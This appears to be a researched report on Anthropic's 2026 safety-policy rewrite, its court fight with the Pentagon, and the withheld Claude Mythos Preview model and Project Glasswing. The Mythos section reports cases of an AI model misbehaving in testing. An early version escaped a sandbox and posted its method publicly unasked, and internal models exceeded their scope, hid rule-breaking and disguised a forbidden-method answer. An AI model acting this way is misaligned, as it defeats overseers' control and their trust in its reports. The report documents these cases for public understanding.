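Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, told *TIME* that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", according to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*. CP24's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (2026) reported that he presented the change as good for safety more than as a concession to competition. He argues that the danger to the world depends on all developers together. If Anthropic stopped while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its place at the frontier, on which its founding bet depends. A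 pause would then satisfy the policy but leave the public less safe.

Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. Anthropic had once hoped that governments would step in by the time its models became dangerous enough to need the higher safety levels. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) admitted that they had not, and that Washington now cared more about competitiveness and growth.

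The company had also expected its thresholds to work as public alarms, but they turned out to be unclear. By 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. It could not show that the risk was high either, even after supporting a long laboratory trial, partly because stronger models appear before such trials finish. Karnofsky argues that a company that paused on evidence like this would persuade few people and might appear to be raising a false alarm.

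Karnofsky argued that the old policy made it harder for Anthropic to assess its models honestly. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years, and he saw no plausible way to have security that could withstand state attackers by then without a pause that might last years. Declaring that a model had crossed one of those thresholds could therefore be "extremely damaging to the company". He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements, but he had felt pressure to find that its models fell short of the thresholds.

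An entry in Anthropic's log shows why that pressure mattered. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, the company ruled that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower threshold for AI research. It conceded that the possibility was becoming harder to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Reaching that threshold would have required a written safety case and ASL-3 security, both fairly easy to provide, but a similar judgement at the next threshold could have stopped the company's work.

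Anthropic overstates one part of its case. It argues that the higher requirements might be impossible to meet alone, and quotes a report by the research organisation RAND that calls RAND's top security standard, level 5, "currently not possible". According to Williams and Freund, the security specified in version 2.2 corresponded to level 4. Anthropic had warned that it might need more than level 4, which would itself be very hard to reach, but the quotation does not show that level 4 was impossible to reach.

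### Whether the pledge was ever a constraint

Critics answer that a promise to stop matters only when stopping requires sacrifice, and that Anthropic withdrew the promise as that moment approached. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) reproduces a comment in which Yudkowsky called the policy "empty" and said he had never believed in it. Mowshowitz considered whether Anthropic had broken promises to people who had relied on them.

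Karnofsky partly concedes the point. He does not believe a policy like this would make any frontier company stop for long on its own, and he says a voluntary pause was never a main goal when he helped develop the idea in 2023 with METR, which evaluates AI models. He recalls thinking then that security against states was unachievable if powerful AI arrived very soon, but he supported the goal anyway because he expected companies to object to impossible demands or "figure something out" later.

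But calling the pledge "empty" goes too far. The policy pushed Anthropic to build the classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and Karnofsky, who saw the work from inside, doubts that the company would otherwise have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks. Building the classifiers required cooperation from many departments with other priorities, and a public commitment helped secure it. The pledge seems to have constrained Anthropic when the sacrifices were bearable. Nobody can know whether it would have held if it had required larger sacrifices, because Anthropic changed it first.

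The complaint about trust is harder to answer. Karnofsky writes that Anthropic had "always" warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. That is true of the policy from its second version onwards, but the first version, from 2023, suggested the opposite. Anthropic wrote when announcing it that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety measures fell behind. A commenter on Karnofsky's post recalled Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company in advance. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

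Anthropic's defenders can still question whether a lone pause would do any good. Karnofsky thinks that some companies close behind the leaders would treat it as an opportunity, and that in the political climate of early 2026 Anthropic would simply have looked "deluded and over-alarmist". Williams and Freund see more value in a pause. They argue that a company that gave up revenue would be giving a believable signal of danger and might prompt governments to act, whereas a company that admitted a high risk in a report and then justified the release would draw less attention. They also fear that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adopting its new reports. Even so, they came to prefer an open change to a promise that Anthropic would probably not have kept.

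The case against a fixed promise to stop is strong, but every developer can make it. If each continues because the others will, only an outside authority can stop any of them, so Anthropic's argument for dropping its pledge is also an argument for binding regulation. Williams and Freund thought Anthropic's lobbying did not go as far as this argument implies it should. Anthropic had given $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that campaigns for AI safeguards, but none of the laws Amodei had asked for in January would have made a developer stop.

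### The coincidence with the Pentagon ultimatum

Anthropic announced the change on the day news broke that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had given the company an ultimatum to lift its limits on military use of Claude. Gizmodo's *Anthropic rolls back safety protocols* said it was hard not to connect the two events. Anthropic told *The Wall Street Journal* that they were unrelated.

The evidence favours the company. Karnofsky says he began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, a year before the ultimatum, and wished it had come much sooner. The restrictions that Hegseth wanted Anthropic to drop were never part of the Responsible Scaling Policy, so loosening the policy gave the Pentagon nothing it had asked for. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, also doubted that military pressure caused the change. In a CNN interview carried by SouthGATV's *Anthropic ditches its core safety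 promise*, he attributed it to the company's confidence in its product, although Anthropic had given different reasons. The main evidence for a link is that the ultimatum and the change came on the same date. The ultimatum could have affected when Anthropic announced the change, but no document or named witness supports even that.

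## The dispute with the Pentagon

In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to bring its AI into military work. Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. Eight months later, after Anthropic refused to drop these limits, the department declared the company a national security risk.

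*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, is the fullest account of the dispute. Judge Rita Lin wrote it in August from the two sides' emails, memos and sworn statements, and most of the facts in it are undisputed. The military had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the department were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The department had given Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, while both exclusions were in force.

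The exclusions were only promises in a contract. Anthropic could not see what the military typed into Claude, and it could not alter a model or switch it off after delivery.

### Friction in 2025

Anthropic's relations with the administration were poor before the contract talks began. Amodei had called Donald Trump a "feudal warlord" before the 2024 election and urged associates to vote for Kamala Harris. In January 2025 he described Stargate, an AI investment project that Trump had promoted, as "chaotic". Anthropic then lobbied Congress against a measure that would have stopped states from regulating AI. Semafor reported that officials also resented the company for hiring people from the Biden administration.

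By September the two sides were arguing over Anthropic's limits on surveillance work by the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Amodei published a rebuttal of "inaccurate claims" about the company in October, and in December he met officials and senators to try to repair relations.

This history made it easy for officials to see any refusal by Anthropic as political. But the Pentagon signed the $200 million agreement during this period, so bad relations alone did not stop the two sides from doing business.

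### "All lawful uses"

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's new AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, including those with other companies.

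The Pentagon's main argument was that its leaders answer to the president and the law, and that a supplier should not have what Hegseth called "veto power" over operational decisions. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the company's limits.

Michael also cited questions an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's part in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports identified the contractor as Palantir, a data-analysis company, and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Michael wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic "would cause their software to stop working". Anthropic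 suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Before the department blacklisted the company, Amodei told officials there that he did not object to that use of Claude.

Amodei defended Anthropic's limit on surveillance by arguing that AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law "was not written to address", so a promise to obey the law would protect Americans less than it seemed to. He defended the limit on autonomous weapons by arguing that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

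The reliability argument is easier for a supplier to make, because manufacturers often say what their products cannot safely do. The surveillance argument substitutes a company's judgement for that of Congress, and an official could fairly reply that legislators should close any gap in the law. But Anthropic was free to refuse to sell on those terms. The Pentagon could have simply bought elsewhere, and the lawsuits arose because the government went further than that.

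### From ultimatum to blacklisting

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, whose account is undisputed, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns "understandable" and raised no doubts about the security of its models. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to make it provide Claude without limits. The threats are hard to reconcile because they imply that Claude is both too dangerous to use and essential to the department.

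Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the access demanded. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and gave agencies such as the Defense Department six months to phase Claude out. Hegseth then accused Anthropic on X of "arrogance and betrayal", announced the designation, and said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with the company. The Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies began cutting off Claude within days.

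Within hours of Hegseth's post, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon, without the constraints Anthropic had sought. Amodei, who had just lost the customer to OpenAI, criticized the deal in a memo to staff that *The Information* published on 4 March. He dismissed its "safety layer" as "safety theater" and called much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon had said about the deal "straight up lies". Some OpenAI employees nevertheless supported Anthropic in court, joining Google employees in a brief they filed in their personal capacities.

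Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March and Anthropic received it the next day, though accounts often date it to 5 March. Amodei announced a court challenge on 5 March in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). The department's justification was a four-page memo in which Michael called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat." The memo was dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth had announced the decision. On the morning of 4 March, Michael sent Amodei revised contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

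### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk twice, under different laws. The 2010 law covers only the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system. The department's 2012 instructions mention foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". The 2018 law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function.

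Anthropic needed two lawsuits because challenges under the 2018 law go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, as Hickey (2026) explained in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*. The company filed both on 9 March. It asked Lin's trial court in San Francisco to strike down the designation under the 2010 law, along with Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic.

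| | 2010 law | 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the danger | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal trial court in San Francisco (Judge Lin) | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| Interim ruling | Designation blocked, 26 March | Request to suspend it refused, 8 April |
| Main ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September |
| Later position | Ruling still in effect in late September | Request for a rehearing pending in mid-November |

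The designations covered less than Hegseth's post did. The one under the 2010 law excluded Anthropic from purchases for national security systems, but that law gave Hegseth no power to bar military contractors from all dealings with the company. Amodei said the vast majority of Anthropic's customers were unaffected.

### The rulings in March and April

Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March, for which Anthropic had to show that it would probably win the case and would suffer serious harm in the meantime. This temporary order stopped the government from enforcing both the designation and Trump's ban, according to CBS News' *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"*. Lin found that officials had probably punished Anthropic for protected speech. The department had cited the company's "hostile manner through the press" in its own records as a reason for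 the designation, and she called this "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". The administration appealed, Metz reported in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. The judges were reluctant to manage the military's access to AI while the United States was at war with Iran. Anthropic had presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. The court described this as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The judges had not yet decided whether the designation was lawful, but agreed to hear the case quickly.

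The Pentagon could therefore keep removing Claude from its systems despite Lin's injunction. At the hearing on 19 May, two of the three judges worried that nobody can fully predict how an AI model will behave. Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

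Hegseth reaffirmed the designation on 3 June, so the dispute was still active when the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 nine days later. But the lawsuits concern decisions by Trump and Hegseth about military and federal purchasing, so the judges' findings cannot establish why the Commerce Department acted.

### Lin's ruling in August

The government had months to strengthen its case. But at a hearing on 30 July, Lin said the record "in some ways, has gotten worse for the government", according to MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims.

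Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. By August the government no longer argued that Anthropic could access models already in use, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model. It now argued only that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because of what the company had told the press.

Lin thought the department's conduct showed that it did not really fear sabotage. Hegseth had considered forcing Anthropic to supply Claude, and Michael had kept negotiating after the designation. She also noted that the government was discussing further work with Anthropic on Mythos Preview. She concluded that officials had wanted to make "a public example" of the company for its "arrogance" in criticising them.

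She also found that Anthropic had been entitled to a hearing before the government acted, and that the record did not show which milder measures the Pentagon had considered. But she left the Pentagon free to choose a different supplier, and she rejected Anthropic's claim that the government had violated the separation of powers.

### The appeals court's answer

A month later, the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Rao, held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. He wrote that Anthropic might shape Claude's behaviour "with noble intentions", but that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

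Anthropic said it had no "kill switch". Katsas answered that the company determines how each new version behaves by training it, and that the Pentagon needs new versions because it cannot use AI that stays "trapped in amber". His argument addresses Lin's point about models already in use, but it applies to every AI developer, since they all train their models. If training counts as a power to manipulate models, Anthropic differed from other developers mainly in openly disagreeing with the Pentagon about how to use them.

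Henderson dissented for much the same reason. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and concluded that it meant deliberate subversion. In her view, the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower 2010 law, so the two rulings are compatible on the statutes. They are harder to reconcile on free speech, because Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for its criticism, while Katsas found that they had excluded it for refusing a contract term.

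Good evidence supports Katsas's view. Hegseth's ultimatum required Anthropic to sign a clause, not to stop criticising the government, and he had already demanded that clause from every AI supplier. But Michael's memo expressly counted the company's dealings with the press against it, and a dispute over a military contract hardly explains why civilian agencies had to stop using Claude. Hegseth had threatened most of that wider ban before Amodei's public refusal, which suggests that it began as pressure to sign. Anger at the company's public statements probably then influenced how he and Trump carried out the ban, but neither motive amounts to a fear of sabotage.

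The case shows that a safety limit can bring a company into conflict with the state even when the two have openly agreed on it beforehand. The Pentagon accepted Anthropic's exclusions when it vetted the company and awarded it work. It treated them as a security problem only after deciding that no supplier should set such limits. Companies without such limits would not have faced this conflict, so Anthropic's caution did make it more vulnerable in this respect, as The Next Web argued.

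On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argued that the majority had relied on a dictionary where Congress's own words pointed to a narrower set of threats. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision left contractors less certain of what could get them excluded. In July, a defence bill in Congress contained language that would stop the Pentagon from designating an American company for declining contract terms.

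### Claude's military use during the dispute

The military kept using Claude while its leaders called it a danger. In early March, Claude was the only AI system in the Pentagon's classified cloud and was in active use, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Decoder's *Anthropic officially deemed supply chain risk, CEO Amodei announces legal challenge*. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that Hegseth was contradicting himself by seeking up to six more months of service from a supplier he considered unsafe. The Pentagon's position is not absurd, because it takes time to replace software that people depend on in a war, but six months is a long time to rely on a company that one seriously expects to sabotage its product.

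Anthropic's limits also allowed Claude to be used in a great deal of warfare. In June, a Bloomberg interviewer asked Amodei about a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which Amnesty International says killed 156 people. He said Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with the strike, but that such a use would not have crossed the company's red lines.

The government's interest in Mythos Preview is more awkward for the Pentagon. On 17 April, nine days after the D.C. Circuit left the designation in force, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on the model. Lin cited news reports from around that time that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying it. Lin noted that the government had offered no evidence to explain why it would want such projects with a company it considered an intolerable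 risk. An agency might accept some risk for a tool that finds software flaws better than any alternative, but that would justify controlling how it used Anthropic's models rather than banning them.

In September the Pentagon said it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products", and the BBC reported the change on 5 October. The removal extended to Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the military uses to analyse data. Anthropic had kept its two limits, but they no longer restrained the Pentagon because it now relied on other suppliers.

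## The model withheld in April

On 7 April 2026, during its fight with the Pentagon, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model. It was so good at breaking into software that Anthropic withheld it from the public and offered it only to organisations that agreed to use it for cybersecurity. News of the model had leaked on 26 March through draft blog posts left in a public database.

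Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model's safety document, states in a footnote that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which no longer covered cyberattacks, did not require it to withhold the model. Anthropic therefore withheld it by choice and gave up sales. But the company also had no written rule for when it could release an equally capable model.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

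A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working attack that uses it. An attacker needs to find the flaw and build the exploit, while a defender can usually fix the flaw without building an exploit. Much of the later argument about Mythos Preview came from treating finding flaws and building exploits as the same skill.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic searched for flaws. Researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated environment with no internet connection and asked the model to find a security flaw. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check, and wrote a report with a demonstration attack. The researchers gave each copy of the model a different file so that they would not all find the same flaw, starting with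 the files the model had rated most promising. Another copy then filtered out trivial reports.

After several weeks the team believed it had found thousands of serious "zero-days", flaws that the software's developers did not know about. Some were in every major operating system and web browser. More than 99% still had no fix, so Anthropic could describe only a few. For some others it published cryptographic hashes of its reports, digital fingerprints that will let outsiders confirm later that it already had them.

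The oldest flaw was 27 years old and was in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When data sent over a network goes missing, the receiving computer reports which ranges arrived, and the sender keeps a list of the gaps. OpenBSD checked the end of each reported range but not the start. An attacker could send a start so far out of range that the arithmetic overflowed, and OpenBSD then treated one number as both too low and too high. It deleted the only gap on its list, tried to attach a new one to the deleted entry, and crashed. The thousand runs that uncovered this flaw and several dozen others cost less than $20,000.

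Mythos Preview could also build attacks. It wrote an exploit for FreeBSD, another operating system, that gave a stranger on the network full control of a server. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it for an attack in the evening and had a working one by morning. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had almost never built a working attack unaided. In a regular internal test on about a thousand open-source projects, Mythos Preview took complete control of ten fully updated programs, while Opus 4.6 took control of none.

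Carlini and colleagues say the model's hacking skill came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, not from training specifically for hacking. If so, other companies would reach the same level simply by building better models. In June Anthropic predicted that many would do so within 6 to 12 months.

### The Firefox exploits

The announcement included a test on Firefox, Mozilla's web browser. Opus 4.6 had earlier found a set of crashes in version 147, and Anthropic asked both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview to turn them into working attacks. Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded in 181 of 250 attempts and gained partial control in another 29.

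Anthropic found that almost all of those 181 successes relied on the same two Firefox bugs, which Mozilla had already fixed. When researchers removed the crashes that those bugs caused, Mythos Preview's success rate fell from 72% to below 5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, did better without the two bugs than with them, which some critics have misread as Sonnet beating Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview remained ahead in both versions of the test, and it could exploit four distinct bugs, while Opus 4.6 could exploit one.

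The target was also easier to attack than a real browser, because the test left out layers of defence that include the "sandbox", a restricted environment in which Firefox runs each website and which is meant to contain an attack. The result is good evidence that the model could recognise an exploitable bug and attack it reliably, but poor evidence of how many real browsers it could have taken over. However, Anthropic separately reported one exploit that chained four flaws and escaped a browser's sandbox.

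### The early version that got out

The system card also describes a test in which Anthropic placed an early version of Mythos Preview on a secured computer that could reach only a few approved online services. A simulated user told the model to try to escape and to message the researcher in charge. The model found a way to reach the wider internet and emailed the researcher. It also posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites, which nobody had asked it to do.

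The user had asked the model to escape, so the posts it made without being asked were more worrying. The computer was separate from the systems that held the model's weights, and the model did not reach Anthropic's internal systems in the test. It could not have copied itself or run independently. In a harder test by outside testers, an early version found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date software.

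Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all of them with early versions. In one, a model asked to stop a single job took down similar jobs belonging to every other user. In rare cases a model broke a rule and then hid it. One model found an answer by a forbidden method and reasoned that its final answer should not look too accurate. Anthropic concluded that the models were pursuing their assigned tasks recklessly, with no hidden goal. It did not see such severe misbehaviour in the final version, which still took reckless shortcuts when less was at stake.

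Anthropic gave the first usable version a 24-hour safety review before opening it to wide internal use on 24 February. The review missed the most concerning behaviour, which appeared only in longer, real tasks. Anthropic nevertheless called Mythos Preview both its best-behaved model and probably its riskiest, comparing it to an expert mountain guide who takes clients up more dangerous climbs. The comparison explains how both claims can be true, but outsiders have little means of checking whether the model is Anthropic's best-behaved.

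### What outsiders found

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, provided the best early check of Mythos Preview's hacking ability. It built a simulated company network, called a cyber range, in which an attacker must complete 32 steps to take full control. The institute estimated that a human would need 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. It also solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

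The model failed on another range, which simulated industrial equipment, but it got stuck on the ordinary office computers there before properly reaching the industrial ones. Anthropic reported that by 22 May the model had solved that range too. Neither result shows that it could beat a well-guarded organisation, because the ranges had no human defenders and few defensive tools, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once somebody had given it access.

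Mozilla announced in *The zero-days are numbered* that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had identified. An earlier search with Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes. Mozilla judged Mythos Preview "every bit as capable" as the best human researchers, but had seen no flaw that an elite researcher could not have found. The model found flaws faster and in greater numbers, and more than 100 people wrote or reviewed code to keep up.

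Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) rates 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Mozilla gives a high rating to flaws that ordinary browsing could trigger, whether or not anyone has a working attack. It assumes that a determined attacker might exploit them, though taking over the browser usually requires combining several flaws. Mozilla's engineers also watched Mythos Preview repeatedly try and fail to get past a defence they had added after earlier attacks.

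The jump from 22 to 271 overstates the difference between the two models, because Mozilla had in the meantime built its own "harness", the software that tells a model where to look, lets it run tests and discards reports it cannot reproduce. Mozilla's engineers credited their progress to both better models and better harnesses, and had already found many flaws by running Opus 4.6 in the new harness.

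Stanislav Fort challenged Anthropic's claims more directly in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. He isolated the code containing flaws that Anthropic had showcased and gave it to small or cheap models that anyone could use. All eight detected the FreeBSD flaw, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes). The OpenBSD flaw was harder. One small model identified the whole problem, while another labeled the code secure.

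In Fort's test, somebody had already picked the faulty function out of a huge body of code, which is a large part of the work. The models were also prone to false alarms. After a reader's challenge, Fort showed six of them the repaired FreeBSD code three times each. Only one correctly cleared it every time, and three reported a flaw every time. Fort argues that a good harness, the system around the model, can handle both the searching and the false alarms, and so matters more than the model. His company, AISLE, builds such a system, so he has a commercial interest in that conclusion. He also has some evidence for it, since by his count AISLE had found more than 180 flaws that outsiders confirmed.

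The full FreeBSD attack needed over 1,000 bytes, but the flaw let an attacker send only about 300 at a time, so Mythos Preview split the attack across 15 requests. None of the cheap models proposed this, although several suggested other approaches, which Fort did not test. He accepts that the ability to invent such a solution may set a model like Mythos Preview apart.

The security expert Bruce Schneier was harsher. In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he called the announcement "a fantastic PR move" and said it was "just not true" that Mythos Preview found vulnerabilities better than other models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, concluded from about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks that the model was a major advance in developing exploits. Both could be right, since finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them are different skills. But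 Schneier probably goes too far, because Mythos Preview scored 83% to Opus 4.6's 67% on CyberGym, which asks models to reproduce known vulnerabilities from a description. That gap is still much smaller than the one in developing exploits.

Anthropic's explanation supports this distinction. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote that the company was most concerned about the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks. The case for withholding Mythos Preview therefore depends on how well the model attacks defended systems, not on whether cheaper models can spot the same bugs. Neither the Firefox test nor the institute's ranges measured how well it attacks defended systems.

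### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave the model to defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that the organisations behind the world's most important software could find and fix its flaws before comparable models reached everyone else. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners: the chip makers Nvidia and Broadcom, the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services, the networking and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. The announcement also mentions over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Amazon, whose warning led to the June order, was therefore in the programme from the start.

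Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. The model was therefore on the market even though Anthropic withheld it from the public, and the programme introduced it to some of the largest customers in the world.

Anthropic monitored the partners' use of the model for signs of misuse but did not block suspicious requests, because testing a defence often requires the same steps as an attack. It planned to block many such requests in any similar model it released to the public.

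On 2 June, Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project. It looked for organisations whose software could cause a catastrophe if attacked, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. The new group included power, water, healthcare and communications organisations, which had been rare among the first partners.

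Published figures for the programme's size differ because they cover different groups. The original "about 50" consists of the 11 named partners and about 40 others. The figure of 150 covers only the organisations that joined in June, and 200 is the approximate total. Fewer than that had access on 2 June, because each new organisation first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. In October Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into a broader scheme with three levels of access for security professionals.

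Bloomberg News reported on 21 April that several unauthorised people had got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. They belonged to a private channel on Discord, a chat service, and reportedly used details from a data breach at Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with training data. The episode is not evidence that anybody used the model for an attack. But Anthropic's plan to restrict the model relied on knowing who had access, and a leak at another company was apparently enough to defeat it.

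### Few of the flaws had fixes

Project Glasswing found flaws much faster than people could repair them. In its progress report of 22 May, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. In a separate count from Anthropic's own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects, the model estimated that 6,202 flaws were serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were both real and serious.

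Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, the people who look after the code, and knew of fixes for 75. Anthropic said the number was low because most reports were recent, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and many were overwhelmed. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

Later counts include flaws of every severity. Openwall (2026), which hosts a software security mailing list, carried the May figures from Anthropic's public dashboard. Around September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared the dashboard with the company's more detailed ledger. The latest totals come from the same dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

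| Date in 2026 | Possible flaws found | Reported to maintainers | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 |
| About September | 26,153 | About 2,500 | 421 on the dashboard, 202 in the ledger |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 |

The often-quoted figure of under 1% comes from dividing the 202 fixes in the ledger by every possible flaw, including thousands that Anthropic had not yet reported, so maintainers could not have fixed them. A fairer measure is the share of reported flaws that had been fixed, which was still low at about 12% in November. Anthropic usually gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes a flaw. Even if all 421 fixes on the September dashboard were for flaws reported by 22 May, they would cover only about a quarter of those reports.

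Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, also found that Claude overstated the severity of flaws, rating 91.5% as high or critical while maintainers gave that rating to 51.3%. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had received five findings from Mythos Preview: one vulnerability, one ordinary bug and three false alarms. Garrity could not explain why the dashboard and the ledger disagreed, and suspected that nobody had reviewed the ledger carefully. He still considered AI very useful for finding flaws.

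These numbers weaken Anthropic's claim of "thousands" of serious vulnerabilities more than they weaken the case for caution. Anthropic held the model back to give defenders time, and by late May defenders had fixed only a small share of the flaws they knew about. When Anthropic released Fable 5 less than three weeks later, most of the reported flaws were probably still unfixed.

### How officials reacted

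Anthropic had warned US officials about the model in March, according to Axios, and had given government organisations early versions to test. Within hours of the announcement on 7 April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called financial executives together to warn them about the model's abilities. Several banks, including Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley, then began testing it at the officials' urging.

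Officials abroad reacted similarly. The Bank of Canada summoned large lenders to a meeting, and authorities in India, Japan and Australia later held talks with banks. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, and Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, praised Anthropic for limiting access. But the limits left some European banks without the model, and Mistral AI, a French developer, began building one for them. Anthropic also turned down a request for access from a member of a Chinese think tank.

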